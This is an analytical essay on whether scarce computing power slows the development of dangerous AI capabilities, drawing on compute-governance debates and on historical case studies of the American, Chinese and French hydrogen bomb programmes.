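# Does limited computing power slow the development of dangerous AI capabilities?

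## What it means for computing power to limit a dangerous technology

Computing power, or compute, is the calculating work that computers can do for a project. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and rate hardware by how many it performs per second (FLOP/s). Weapons designers have used compute to simulate explosions since the 1940s. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers need far more, both to build their systems and to run them. People who want to slow a dangerous technology therefore often propose limiting the computers used for it. With AI, they worry mainly about hazardous capabilities, meaning a system's ability to give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyber attacks, or to automate AI research itself.

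*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives practical reasons for policymakers' interest in compute. Chips are physical goods that two users cannot have at once, and officials can count and track them, which is easier because the supply chain has a few narrow points. Officials cannot count talent in the same way. But an input can be easy to control and still have little influence on the outcome. If compute determines the pace of AI development, a government that withholds it gains time for safety research and diplomacy. If it does not, the restriction harms science and commerce and causes little delay. Delay also has drawbacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people who already exist,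 he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

### Five quantities

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which developers set by running a calculation over data. Training compute is the number of operations in that calculation. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

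Inference compute is the computation needed to run the finished model on a task. If one answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, the training run just described equals about 170 billion answers. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. Users can also apply much more inference compute to one hard question by letting the model work through intermediate steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

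Before the final training run, developers do trial runs to look for better methods. These use experimental compute, which can cost many times as much as the compute for the final run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that a shortage of chips would hinder the search for methods at least as much as the production of models.

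Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP and a new one reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴, efficiency has risen fourfold. Barnett cites estimates of the actual increase that range from threefold to 60-fold per year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Economists who model AI progress, as in *GATE* (2025), use it as their central input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives recent growth of around 4.5 times a year for training compute and over 10 times for effective training compute, which implies that methods become roughly 2.2 times as efficient each year. If improvements made after the main training run are included, effective compute grows more than 30 times a year. Extra hardware accounts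 for less than half of that larger figure on a logarithmic scale.

A chip shortage could stop more than that share of progress. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so some of the gains the accounts credit to algorithms may have depended on plentiful compute.

### What a shortage can delay or change

A shortage of computing power can delay when anyone first has a capability, delay when many others have it, or mainly change how people develop it. These effects are easy to confuse, but a policy can succeed at one and fail at another.

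*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates a capability's first arrival from its spread by distinguishing two effects of better algorithms. Under the "access effect", training a model to a given level of performance takes less compute each year, so poorer developers can reach it. Under the "performance effect", a fixed amount of compute trains a better model each year, so richer developers move ahead again. Suppose a capability needs 8 units of compute today and efficiency doubles every year. A developer with 4 units reaches it after one year, and a developer with 1 unit after three. If everyone had half as much compute, both would reach it a year later. If only the poorer developer's compute were halved, the capability would still first arrive after one year but would take a year longer to spread.

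If a developer's compute falls by a factor *c* and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the delay is ln *c* / ln *g* years. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 for *g*. A tenfold cut in compute therefore causes a delay of 2.1 years at the low end of that range and a little under seven months at the high end. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone changes the delay from the same restriction almost fourfold. The rule assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its old speed during the shortage. If the shortage limits the experiments that efficiency gains depend on, the delay will be longer.

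For misuse, the spread of a dangerous capability may matter more than its first appearance, since a model on thousands of private machines poses a different problem from the same model inside one careful company. The gap between first appearance and spread looks short at present. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that frontier models have only a small lead over open models that run on a personal computer, and concludes that new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Copying is also cheaper than discovery. Epoch AI points out that if most of the leader's money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can skip much of the cost. Both tendencies could make it harder to hold followers back by denying them chips.

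A switch to a different method is harder to see in the statistics. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of its GPT language models, but GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. Developers had meanwhile found large gains in work done after the initial training. A shortage of computing power may not have caused that shift, but an official who judged models only by the size of their training runs would still have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Weapons designers who lack a computer can run a physical test instead of a calculation, or choose a design that is easier to calculate. The hydrogen bomb is the standard historical example of a project in which these alternatives mattered.

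### Three positions

One group holds that scarce computing power slows the development of dangerous AI. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest case. A small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres. Governments could therefore ban training runs above a threshold, move all large clusters into monitored sites and track each new chip from the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades.

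Barnett, though, argues for combining limits on compute with other measures, since on his account scarce compute alone would only delay dangerous AI. He expects that governments would also need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the amount of compute that a dangerous model requires. If a single consumer GPU could ever train such a model, he thinks control through compute would likely become infeasible. He also wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because inspectors could hardly verify afterwards that every copy was gone.

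Others accept that compute matters but doubt that a shortage causes much delay, because researchers can look for better algorithms, copy what has worked elsewhere, or test where they cannot calculate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, takes a moderate version of this view. It predicts that limits on compute would slow the growth of that length "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. The disagreement depends mainly on whether researchers can find and check better algorithms on small machines. If they can, a chip shortage mostly redirects their effort, but if promising methods show their value only in large runs, the shortage also slows the search for better algorithms. Automation makes the effect harder to predict, because AI systems that do the work of research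 engineers would relieve a shortage of people but would also use inference compute.

The third view, that abundant compute is safer, starts from a preference for gradual change. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a slow transition to AGI (AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) gives institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it. The version reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* adds that early development would probably make the transition slower, "due to less of a compute overhang". An overhang is existing compute that nobody is yet using to develop AI, so capability could jump once a limit is lifted or someone finds a better method. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang. For instance, in a numerical scenario in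 *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that waits a year can retrace its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly states the assumption behind this view, which is that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, research effort and data. If this is right, developers can extrapolate and prepare safeguards before they need them. But capabilities will rise smoothly over time only if the inputs do too. Even if the assumption is correct, a sudden release of stored-up compute could produce a sudden advance, which is why its defenders care so much about overhangs.

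Readers soon objected to OpenAI's argument. One commenter under *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* asked why anyone worried about an overhang would raise money to make more chips. Another observed that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to increase their spending on compute, which already looks like a large overhang.

The overhang argument also applies to rules that forbid the use of chips while factories keep making them, because idle chips then pile up. A restriction on production leaves no such pile. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* draws this conclusion about Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause progress in software while continuing to build computers. To avoid an overhang, its author leans towards banning new chip plants and data-centre hardware instead, and letting capabilities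 grow slowly through software.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of Plan A's co-authors, defends the original arrangement. It argues that governments can guard chips more easily than ideas, and that developers with spare compute can use safer but less efficient methods. The author concedes that if the agreement collapsed, the extra computers would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous. The author estimates a 95% chance of a great future under a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50% under a crude ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal judgements with no data behind them, but they show that someone can favour abundant compute under a working agreement and still prefer harsh compute caps to no restraint.

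### How to tell whether compute is the bottleneck

If scarce computing power slows dangerous AI, projects with similar knowledge but fewer computers should finish later, and hazardous capabilities should appear only in models built with large compute budgets. Evidence of a weak effect would include poorly equipped projects that finish nearly on time and methods from small experiments that keep their advantage at large scale. The case for abundant computing power requires more evidence. Capability would have to rise steadily where compute grows steadily and jump when a restriction is lifted, and people would have to use the years of gradual growth to prepare.

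All of this evidence is easy to misread because a project can be short of computing power without being slowed by it. An input is a bottleneck when its shortage sets the project's pace while the other inputs are available. Scientists nearly always have more calculations to run than their computers can handle, so complaints, queues and fully occupied computers occur whether or not computing power is holding a project back. Suppose a weapons programme needs ten months for its calculations and, over the same period, builders need fourteen months to finish a plant that will produce the material. Doubling the number of computers would cut the calculations to five months, but the programme would still take fourteen. If the plant took only six months, the extra computers would shorten the programme from ten months to six, and the plant would become the bottleneck. With the original computers, the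 staff would wait ten months for their results in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires asking what more computing power would have changed.

Economists express how much computing power limits progress as an elasticity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of progress as the research productivity of current AI models multiplied by research compute raised to a power, ε. If ε is zero, extra compute has no effect, and if it is one, doubling compute doubles the pace. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the compute gives twice the pace. Forethought reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute would make an AI-driven burst of research about five times as fast, which implies an ε of about 0.7. Cutting compute to one tenth would stretch a year's progress to a little over three years with Gan's value and to about five with the AI Futures Project's.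 But Gan assumes his value, and the AI Futures Project's estimate is for a period that has not happened.

The elasticity can also vary between projects. It may be high for a project with only a few computers and close to zero for one that is short of data or electricity. Bengio and colleagues name both shortages as constraints that could slow AI before 2030. Anyone who claims that compute was the bottleneck therefore has to specify how much more compute, for which project and at what date. Historians can't rerun a weapons programme or a company's history with extra computers, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as comparing rival projects with unequal computing power or studying the months after a faster computer arrived. AI researchers are better placed because they can train the same kind of model at several scales and measure the difference.

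## The American hydrogen bomb, 1942 to 1952

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses a fission bomb to start a reaction that fuses light atoms, and it can be hundreds of times as powerful. American physicists began serious work on the idea in 1942, tested a fission bomb in July 1945 and exploded their first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The interval between those two tests was longer than China's would be and shorter than France's, and the Americans were short of computers for nearly all of it.

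Anne Fitzpatrick, a historian who worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had access to its classified records. She has given two rather different accounts of how the shortage of computing power affected the programme. Her article *Teller's Technical Nemeses* attributes the slow arrival of the hydrogen bomb mainly to this shortage. Her dissertation, *Igniting The Light Elements* (1998), describes computing as one of several serious problems and calls it incorrect to say that computing slowed the programme as a whole. The sequence of calculations helps to show which account is more accurate.

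### From hand calculation to the ENIAC

The physicist Enrico Fermi suggested the hydrogen bomb to Edward Teller in 1941, and Teller became its chief advocate. Teller and Emil Konopinski calculated by hand that a fission bomb could ignite a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When Teller presented this at a conference in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Hans Bethe checked the figures and found that Teller had ignored an effect that would drain energy away. The physicists kept the idea, which they called the Super, but gave the fission bomb priority. In 1943 the governing board at Los Alamos recommended that no more than one person work on the Super full time. Early in 1944 Teller had to tell the board that the energy loss was a much bigger obstacle than he had thought.

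By the spring of 1945 Teller had concluded that the problem was too complex for "hand computers", the people who did calculations at desk machines. He asked for time on punched-card accounting machines at Columbia University, because work on the fission bomb fully occupied the laboratory's own. Before his group had the problem ready, the mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to Los Alamos, found a faster machine, the ENIAC, an electronic computer that the Army was paying the University of Pennsylvania to build for artillery tables. The war ended before the engineers had finished it, and the Super became its first full-length problem.

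The ENIAC ran calculations on the Super for about six weeks, from December 1945 to January 1946, using a million punched cards. One of the project's directors gave its speed as 333 multiplications a second. Running nonstop, it would have done about 1.2 billion multiplications in that time. A single chip of the kind in the earlier training example performs as many operations in three millionths of a second. The ENIAC's memory held about 1,000 bits, enough for some twenty ten-digit numbers. The three physicists who ran the problem therefore had to work in one dimension, which requires far less computation because conditions can vary only along a line. They calculated only whether the Super would ignite, not whether the burning would then spread. They also left out several physical effects, including the energy loss that Bethe had noticed in 1942.

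The three described the run as an exercise and counted much of the time as education. Teller took it more seriously. In April 1946 he held a conference at Los Alamos to review the results, and its report concluded that a Super could probably be built and would work. According to Fitzpatrick, that optimism was based on a minority of the ENIAC runs. One of the three, Anthony Turkevich, remembered the results as unpromising. Robert Serber, another physicist who attended, found the conclusion "incredible". He and Teller agreed on some changes, but they never appeared in the final text. The report seems to have persuaded many of the laboratory's scientists that the Super needed only a modest amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and that belief lasted until 1950. The limited computing had arguably done more harm than having none would have, because it made a guess seem more reliable.

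### Waiting for better machines

Most of the senior scientists, including Teller, left after the war. In a report on a 1947 review, Teller recommended waiting about two years, until more experiments, tests and calculations were available, before deciding whether to work hard on the Super. He hoped fast electronic computers would do the calculations.

Los Alamos got its own computer later than von Neumann had expected. He had begun planning a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton in 1945, and Los Alamos decided to build a copy. In July 1948 he thought the laboratory could have its machine by the end of 1949 or the first half of 1950. Nicholas Metropolis, who had helped to run the ENIAC problem, did not return to build it until January 1949, and his team finished it in the spring of 1952. Fitzpatrick traces part of the delay to a housing shortage. The town of Los Alamos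 had been built as a temporary wartime camp, and the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, had nowhere to house new staff, including the people who would build the computer.

The laboratory had some machine time in these years but used nearly all of it for fission weapons. Apart from the run of 1945–46, the ENIAC did no hydrogen bomb work before 1949. It was also unreliable, especially after the Army moved it to Maryland. Carson Mark, who led the laboratory's Theoretical Division from 1947, complained in early 1949 that the machine was still at an experimental stage for serious work.

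Late in 1948 von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a new calculation of the Super, and a team set out to include effects that the first calculation had omitted. Von Neumann at first expected the ENIAC or an IBM machine in New York to need about six months and the IAS computer a few weeks. By May 1949 he had reduced the IAS figure to between 24 and 30 hours. He once estimated that the job would take 100 human computers four years, while Ulam had suggested that 50 or 100 might manage it in six months. These estimates range from 25 to 400 person-years, perhaps because the two men had different versions of the problem in mind. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, von Neumann's figures imply that the IAS machine would work as fast as about 27,000 people.

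The IAS computer was still not ready when the team finished its plan, so the team cut the problem down to fit the ENIAC. Rather than wait, Ulam and another mathematician, Cornelius Everett, worked through a simplified version of the team's plan with slide rules and desk calculators. They used the Monte Carlo method, which Ulam and von Neumann had developed in 1946 and 1947. Equations that describe every particle at once were too hard to solve, so they followed a sample of particles, used random numbers to decide what happened to each one at every step, and treated the sample as representative.

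By the end of February 1950 their results showed that the Super would fizzle with the amount of tritium Teller had assumed. Josephine Elliott, Françoise Ulam and Joan Houston repeated the calculation by hand with more tritium, and the Super still fizzled. Calculations on the ENIAC that spring and summer gave the same result, and the team running them stopped when the results looked hopeless and their contract for machine time ran out. Fermi and Ulam then supervised hand calculations of the other half of the problem, whether the burning would spread once it had started. All four attempts, each with different assumptions, predicted failure.

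A few people with desk calculators got the main answer before any of the new computers was ready. Their method had been available since 1947, and if someone had tried it then, the laboratory might have learned of the problem two or three years earlier without any new machine. This is an early example of substitution, in which a better algorithm and more human effort replace hardware.

Most of the experts accepted the 1950 verdict against the Super, but without better machines they could not prove it to someone determined to disagree. Teller told the scientific advisers of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme, that the calculations were too crude and that a fuller one might rescue the Super. Fermi replied that a fuller one would only confirm the bad news. In June 1951 Bradbury still expected no significant progress on the question until the new Los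 Alamos computer could run the full calculation.

### The design that worked

In January 1951 Ulam took a new idea to Bradbury and then to Teller. Ulam and Teller reported on it in March. In April a paper under Teller's name added a second essential part, which he and his colleague Frederic de Hoffman had worked out. The combined design became known as the Teller–Ulam design, or the "Sausage". By September the laboratory was planning its 1952 test around it.

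This design got the computer time that the Super had lacked. The physicist John Wheeler set up a group at Princeton to calculate part of it on the IAS computer, but that machine was late again, so the group used the SEAC, a new computer at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. The Los Alamos computer, the MANIAC, came into service in the spring of 1952 and was immediately used for the new design. Wheeler reported in September that the device would probably burn very well. The test in November, code-named Mike, released energy equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT.

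Twenty months had passed since Ulam and Teller's report. More computers might have shortened that period somewhat, but the laboratory also had to engineer and build the device, and the calculations were ready in time.

### The case for computing as the bottleneck

According to Fitzpatrick's article, Los Alamos could not find out whether the Super would work because the calculation was too large for any machine of the 1940s, so its scientists spent years on a design they could neither confirm nor abandon. They succeeded once they switched to a design that was easier to calculate, just as new machines were ending what Mark called a "log-jam" in computing. Nobody ran a full calculation of the Super until the late 1960s, on a much later generation of computers.

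Bradbury's testimony supports her. In 1953 a congressional committee asked him how much time the country had lost. He replied that the machines essential for calculating current weapons had existed only since 1951, and that progress would have been impossible without them. Computing also influenced what the scientists chose to study. According to an official history that Fitzpatrick cites, the 1946 conference worked with a particular model of the Super more because theorists could treat it mathematically than because it was practical for engineers.

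The late date of the full calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation may have been possible long before anyone ran it. Once Los Alamos had a working design, it had little reason to use scarce machine time on a design it had dropped. However, the physicist Rolf Landshoff had warned colleagues in 1948 that any realistic simulation of the Super would need a better computer than the IAS machine. Von Neumann's estimate of 24 to 30 hours was probably too low.

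It is also unclear how much easier the new design was to calculate. According to the article, it was easier, though still difficult. In the dissertation, Fitzpatrick writes that it required mathematical analysis as difficult as the Super's. She does not show that the scientists changed course because the new design was easier to calculate. On her account, they changed because it looked feasible and did not need tritium. A more manageable calculation probably helped them finish by late 1952, but it does not explain how they found the design.

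In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that its leaders regarded as a true hydrogen bomb, after doing the calculations without fast electronic computers. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that teams of human calculators did the work at first. He also wrote that his colleagues had given minimal thought to the Soviet counterpart of the Super, because they lacked the resources to pursue two designs. The comparison with the American program is imperfect, since the Soviet device had about one twenty-fifth of Mike's power and historians disagree about whether to call it thermonuclear. Still, it suggests that a lack of computers can rule out one design while leaving others within reach. In the dissertation, Fitzpatrick rejects the broader claim for this reason.

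### Tritium, aircraft, priority and the missing idea

Tritium could well have been the bottleneck if the Super had looked sound on paper. It had to be made in nuclear reactors, and a 1945 estimate put its cost at $40,000 a gram. Making it also meant giving up plutonium for fission bombs. Teller and Wheeler reckoned that producing a kilogram of tritium used as many neutrons as producing 80 kilograms of plutonium. The AEC's reactors could have made the amount envisaged in 1946 within a few years by taking capacity from the fission programme, but not the amount implied by the 1950 calculations. Bradbury told the AEC in November 1950 that the rising cost and tritium requirement would delay a test of the Super until at least 1954, so the laboratory would have had to wait for materials even with unlimited computing.

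The two shortages were connected. *Making Light of the Light Elements*, the chapter of Fitzpatrick's dissertation on nuclear materials, explains that the tritium problem stayed hidden for years partly because the laboratory understood the Super so poorly. Only the calculations of 1950 showed how serious it was. Because the estimates kept climbing that year, Bradbury could not tell the AEC how much tritium to make, which held back its plans for new plants. Better calculations in 1946 would have revealed the tritium shortage sooner but would not have relieved it. The new design removed the problem, so tritium did not delay the test that took place.

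The lack of a suitable aircraft mattered less. The Super would have been so heavy that only the largest American bomber could have lifted it, and the crew could not have escaped the explosion. The Air Force looked into flying bombers by remote control. The lack of an aircraft did not postpone the first test, because the device tested in 1952 was far too large for any aircraft to deliver. It probably did make the armed forces less interested in asking for a hydrogen bomb.

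Political priority had a much larger effect. Before 1950 no president had ordered a hydrogen bomb, the AEC had no clear policy on it and the armed forces knew little about it. The Theoretical Division at Los Alamos shrank from 35 senior theorists in 1945 to eight in 1946, and had only 14 in 1948. After the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949, President Truman decided in January 1950 that the work should go ahead. Los Alamos moved to a six-day week, planned to hire several hundred people and tested a hydrogen device less than three years after his decision.

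Von Neumann's estimate that the calculation would take 100 human computers four years best illustrates how low a priority the Super was. He meant it to show how badly the laboratory needed a machine, but it also shows that the laboratory could have got the answer without one. If the work had begun in early 1946, it would have ended in early 1950, about when Ulam and Everett reported. During the war the government had gathered about 60,000 workers to build a single plutonium plant, so it could surely have found 100 people with desk calculators for a project it considered urgent. According to Fitzpatrick, neither Bradbury nor the AEC ever proposed a large effort of this kind. The laboratory did lack staff and houses after the war, but a determined government could have ended both shortages.

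People at the time often blamed a shortage of staff or indifference, rather than a lack of computers, for the slow progress. In August 1950 Teller and Wheeler wrote that theoretical analysis was the bottleneck because of a "shortage of the right men", although they hoped that the new computers would help. Von Neumann told a congressional aide in 1953 that the work had resumed in 1950 almost exactly where it had stopped in 1946. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner attributed the gap mainly to indifference. Von Neumann had done more than anyone to get computers for the laboratory, so he was well placed to notice if a lack of them had caused the gap. Teller claimed that the country had lost four years and five months, but he was by then a bitter critic of Los Alamos, and he did not mention that he had left it in 1946 or that he had recommended a delay himself.

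Priority does not fully explain the timing either. Fitzpatrick points out that the laboratory still took almost three years after Truman's decision, and that it had no workable design for the first of them. Money and staff could not guarantee that someone would think of one. The historians Richard Rhodes and Chuck Hansen blame Teller's fixation on the Super for the late discovery. Fitzpatrick answers that nobody can prove he was the main obstacle, and that asking why the bomb took so long assumes it should have taken less time. But his attachment to the Super did have visible effects. When Fermi raised one ingredient of the later design at a meeting in the autumn of 1950, Teller dismissed it. Nobody proposed a workable design until more than eight of the ten years between the Berkeley conference and the Mike test had passed.

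Los Alamos could also replace some calculation with nuclear tests. In March 1950 Bradbury told the AEC that the tests planned for 1951 would take the place of detailed theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb. He warned that this method used up scarce bomb material and carried a higher risk of failure than the laboratory's usual practice. One of those tests confirmed that a fission bomb could start a fusion reaction, before the laboratory had a computer that could simulate a hydrogen bomb in full.

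### What faster machines in 1946 would have changed

If Los Alamos had owned the MANIAC in 1946 instead of 1952, it would still have had only eight senior theorists to decide how to use it, and most of their work concerned fission bombs. Mark told congressional investigators in 1950 that setting up a problem took longer than running it. The calculations would also have relied on unreliable wartime measurements of how readily the fusion reactions occur, so a faster machine would have given a more exact answer based on doubtful data. When the laboratory repeated the measurements after Truman's decision, the new values at first made the Super look worse and then, after further checks, supported the earlier optimism.

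Even so, it would probably have exposed the Super's weakness by 1947 or 1948. Ulam and Everett found the weakness with far less equipment, and the MANIAC could have included the effects that the ENIAC run left out. The shortage of computing may therefore have delayed the discovery by two or three years, although the laboratory could have avoided much of that delay by doing the hand calculations sooner.

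Whether a working bomb would also have come sooner depends on what prompted Ulam's idea. It came less than a year after the first bad results, and Ulam recalled that Teller by then accepted that the old scheme might not work. If the failure of the Super prompted the search for an alternative, an earlier failure might have led to an earlier discovery. But the laboratory of 1948 lacked the staff and political backing that made it possible to test the 1951 idea within twenty months. Finding the error two or three years earlier could easily have brought the weapon forward by much less, or not at all.

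Learning earlier that the Super would fail could even have slowed the programme. In the late 1940s the AEC's advisers valued the Super largely as an interesting problem that would attract physicists to Los Alamos. Clearly showing in 1947 that it would fail might have ended their interest. Truman made his decision about a month before Ulam and Everett had their results, when the Super was still the leading design and nobody had shown that it would fail. If the laboratory had already known that it would, advocates of a hydrogen bomb would have had to ask for a major programme without a promising design.

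## Hydrogen bombs in China and France

Four more countries tested hydrogen bombs between 1953 and 1968. Some of their designers relied on people doing arithmetic and others on an American supercomputer, so the five programmes offer a rough check on whether better computers meant faster progress. A simple measure of progress is the time from a country's first fission test to its first thermonuclear test. The intervals below follow *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008). For part of the period, Billaud directed the laboratory that designed France's nuclear weapons, and much of the article is his own testimony.

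| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Interval | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3½ months | ENIAC, then SEAC and MANIAC |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 | 4 years | Human calculators at first, no fast electronic computers |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months | Not named by Billaud and Journé |
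| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | Type 104 and J501 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | American machines, including an IBM Stretch |

Computing power does not appear to have set the pace. France was the slowest, although Billaud says his laboratory had powerful computers of a kind the Americans lacked in the late 1940s. The Soviet Union took little more than half as long as the United States, and according to Fitzpatrick it did so without fast electronic computers. The British interval can't be used to judge the effect of computing power without a record of the computers Britain had.

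The intervals are less exact than they look. Many Chinese experts count a smaller test in December 1966 as their country's first hydrogen bomb, which shortens the Chinese interval to two years and two months. Chinese physicists also classed the type of bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1953 as a boosted fission bomb, which uses some fusion fuel to increase its power. By that standard, the Soviet interval would be longer than four years. A country can also start work on a hydrogen bomb well before its first fission test, as China did.

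### China's slide rules and shared machines

In *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, Zhang (2024) reconstructs the programme from Chinese memoirs and other published material. In December 1960, almost four years before China's first fission test, officials set up a separate group to study hydrogen bomb theory, so that the fission designers could concentrate on their own work. The physicist Yu Min joined a month later and became the programme's leading theorist. The group grew to nearly 40 people. China reached the test of December 1966 six years after setting up the group.

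Yu's group had little equipment. Caixin Global's *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93*, an obituary of Yu, lists the group's main calculating tools as a slide rule, a blackboard and a simple vacuum-tube computer, the type 104. Foreign embargoes forced the scientists to work from scratch. Neither the obituary nor Zhang gives the speed of the type 104 or of the J501, the computer the designers later used in Shanghai.

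Early in 1965 the ministry in charge merged Yu's group with the main weapons institute and set 1968 as the date for a first test. The theorists began with two designs. One resembled the Super, a failed American design. A team simulated it many times with the Monte Carlo method and found that every version lost more energy than it produced, so the theorists dropped it. Calculations on the other design, a boosted bomb, also fell well short of the target. The work on both designs took about five months, whereas American physicists had needed from 1942 to 1950 to reach a similar conclusion about the Super. Electronic computers probably account for part of the difference. But the Chinese theorists also had the first design, which Yu had developed before the merger, and the Monte Carlo method, which did not exist when Teller began work on the Super.

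In late September 1965, Yu and more than 50 colleagues took their programs from Beijing to Shanghai. They stayed for nearly 100 days and took turns in the computer room around the clock. The computers were so unstable that the physicists had to verify each calculation by hand. Zhang doesn't say how much machine time was available, but the group was presumably short of it, since they traveled to another city and worked through the night. This shortage does not show that computing was the bottleneck, because the group might have been waiting for an idea anyway.

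The group's official task was to improve the boosted bomb, but Yu doubted that this would ever lead to a true hydrogen bomb. He worked out why it would not while preparing and giving two weeks of lectures to his younger colleagues. Then one run by a programmer, Liu Yuqin, produced a surprisingly powerful simulated explosion, which caused great excitement in the computer room. The physicists soon found that Liu had entered a wrong value. According to two members of the group, the physicists nevertheless learned from the mistake which physical condition mattered most.

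By the end of October Yu had a new scheme. The group ran it on the J501 on the evening of 1 November and again the next day, and the results were as he had expected. Programmers then wrote a special Monte Carlo program in a week, which normally took one or two months. Three full days of computing with it confirmed that the scheme was feasible.

Even if a computer twice as fast had halved the entire stay in Shanghai, the programme would have saved only about 50 days in six years. The real gain would have been smaller, because much of the time went on thinking, lecturing and writing programs. The December 1966 test came almost fourteen months after Yu's first successful runs. The designers spent more than three of those months on detonation experiments, and the Cultural Revolution put their work behind schedule. Faster computers could have helped more between 1961 and 1964, but neither account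 mentions a result from those years that the theorists had to wait for.

A shortage of plutonium could also have held China back. The boosted bomb that officials had ordered needed extra plutonium to reach its intended power, and China would not have that plutonium until 1968. Yu's idea removed this obstacle, much as the 1951 design had removed the American need for tritium.

### France had the computer and lacked the idea

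Billaud and Journé attribute France's slow progress mainly to a lack of official support. The Defence Ministry refused to pay for thermonuclear research, partly because the war in Algeria was expensive and the armed forces wanted conventional weapons. In July 1962 a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible date for the first thermonuclear test. President de Gaulle wondered whether France could do it sooner but added that such things took a lot of time. In 1963 he confirmed that the planned missile submarines would carry a fission weapon. The design laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, which Billaud directed from 1962 to 1966, therefore worked mostly on fission bombs.

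In June 1965 the head of the laboratory's fusion branch asked for all the available computing power to develop a new simulation program. He said this was the only sure way to solve the hydrogen bomb problem, and some of his colleagues also thought the existing programs were wrong or inadequate. Billaud refused because the laboratory could not abandon its other tasks and because he believed the physicists lacked a concept for the weapon, which a more refined program would not supply. When the branch head persisted, Billaud replaced him with a younger physicist, Luc Dagens.

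Later events mostly support Billaud. Two nuclear tests in the autumn of 1966 disappointed the thermonuclear researchers but confirmed that the simulation programs and the physical data were sound. Nobody could have been sure of this in June 1965, so the branch head's request was less unreasonable than it looks in Billaud's account. Billaud needed the computer too. He and Dagens made many runs on the IBM Stretch to find the conditions under which the fusion fuel would burn well, and by the end of 1965 they knew roughly what a design had to achieve, but not how to achieve it.

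For some of the next two years, the laboratory had a suitable computer but did not use it on the most promising ideas. Billaud lost his post in March 1966, after de Gaulle visited Limeil and was unimpressed. In January 1967, Billaud circulated a long report setting out his approach and sketching possible devices. Dagens found the devices implausible, and nobody ran a calculation to check them.

Calculations on the computer helped the French find the missing idea a few months later. Joseph Crozier, who was running calculations at Limeil, noticed an effect in the results that he could not explain. His colleague Bernard Lemaire explained it, and in early April Michel Carayol devised a way to use it in a weapon, independently finding the equivalent of Teller and Ulam's idea.

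The surprises in Shanghai and Limeil are the best evidence from these two programmes that computing speeds up discovery. In both cases, people running routine calculations saw something nobody had been looking for, and a laboratory that can do more runs has more chances of this happening. But both groups already included someone who had been asking the right question for months. Without Yu or Lemaire, their colleagues might have mistaken the odd results for faults in the program.

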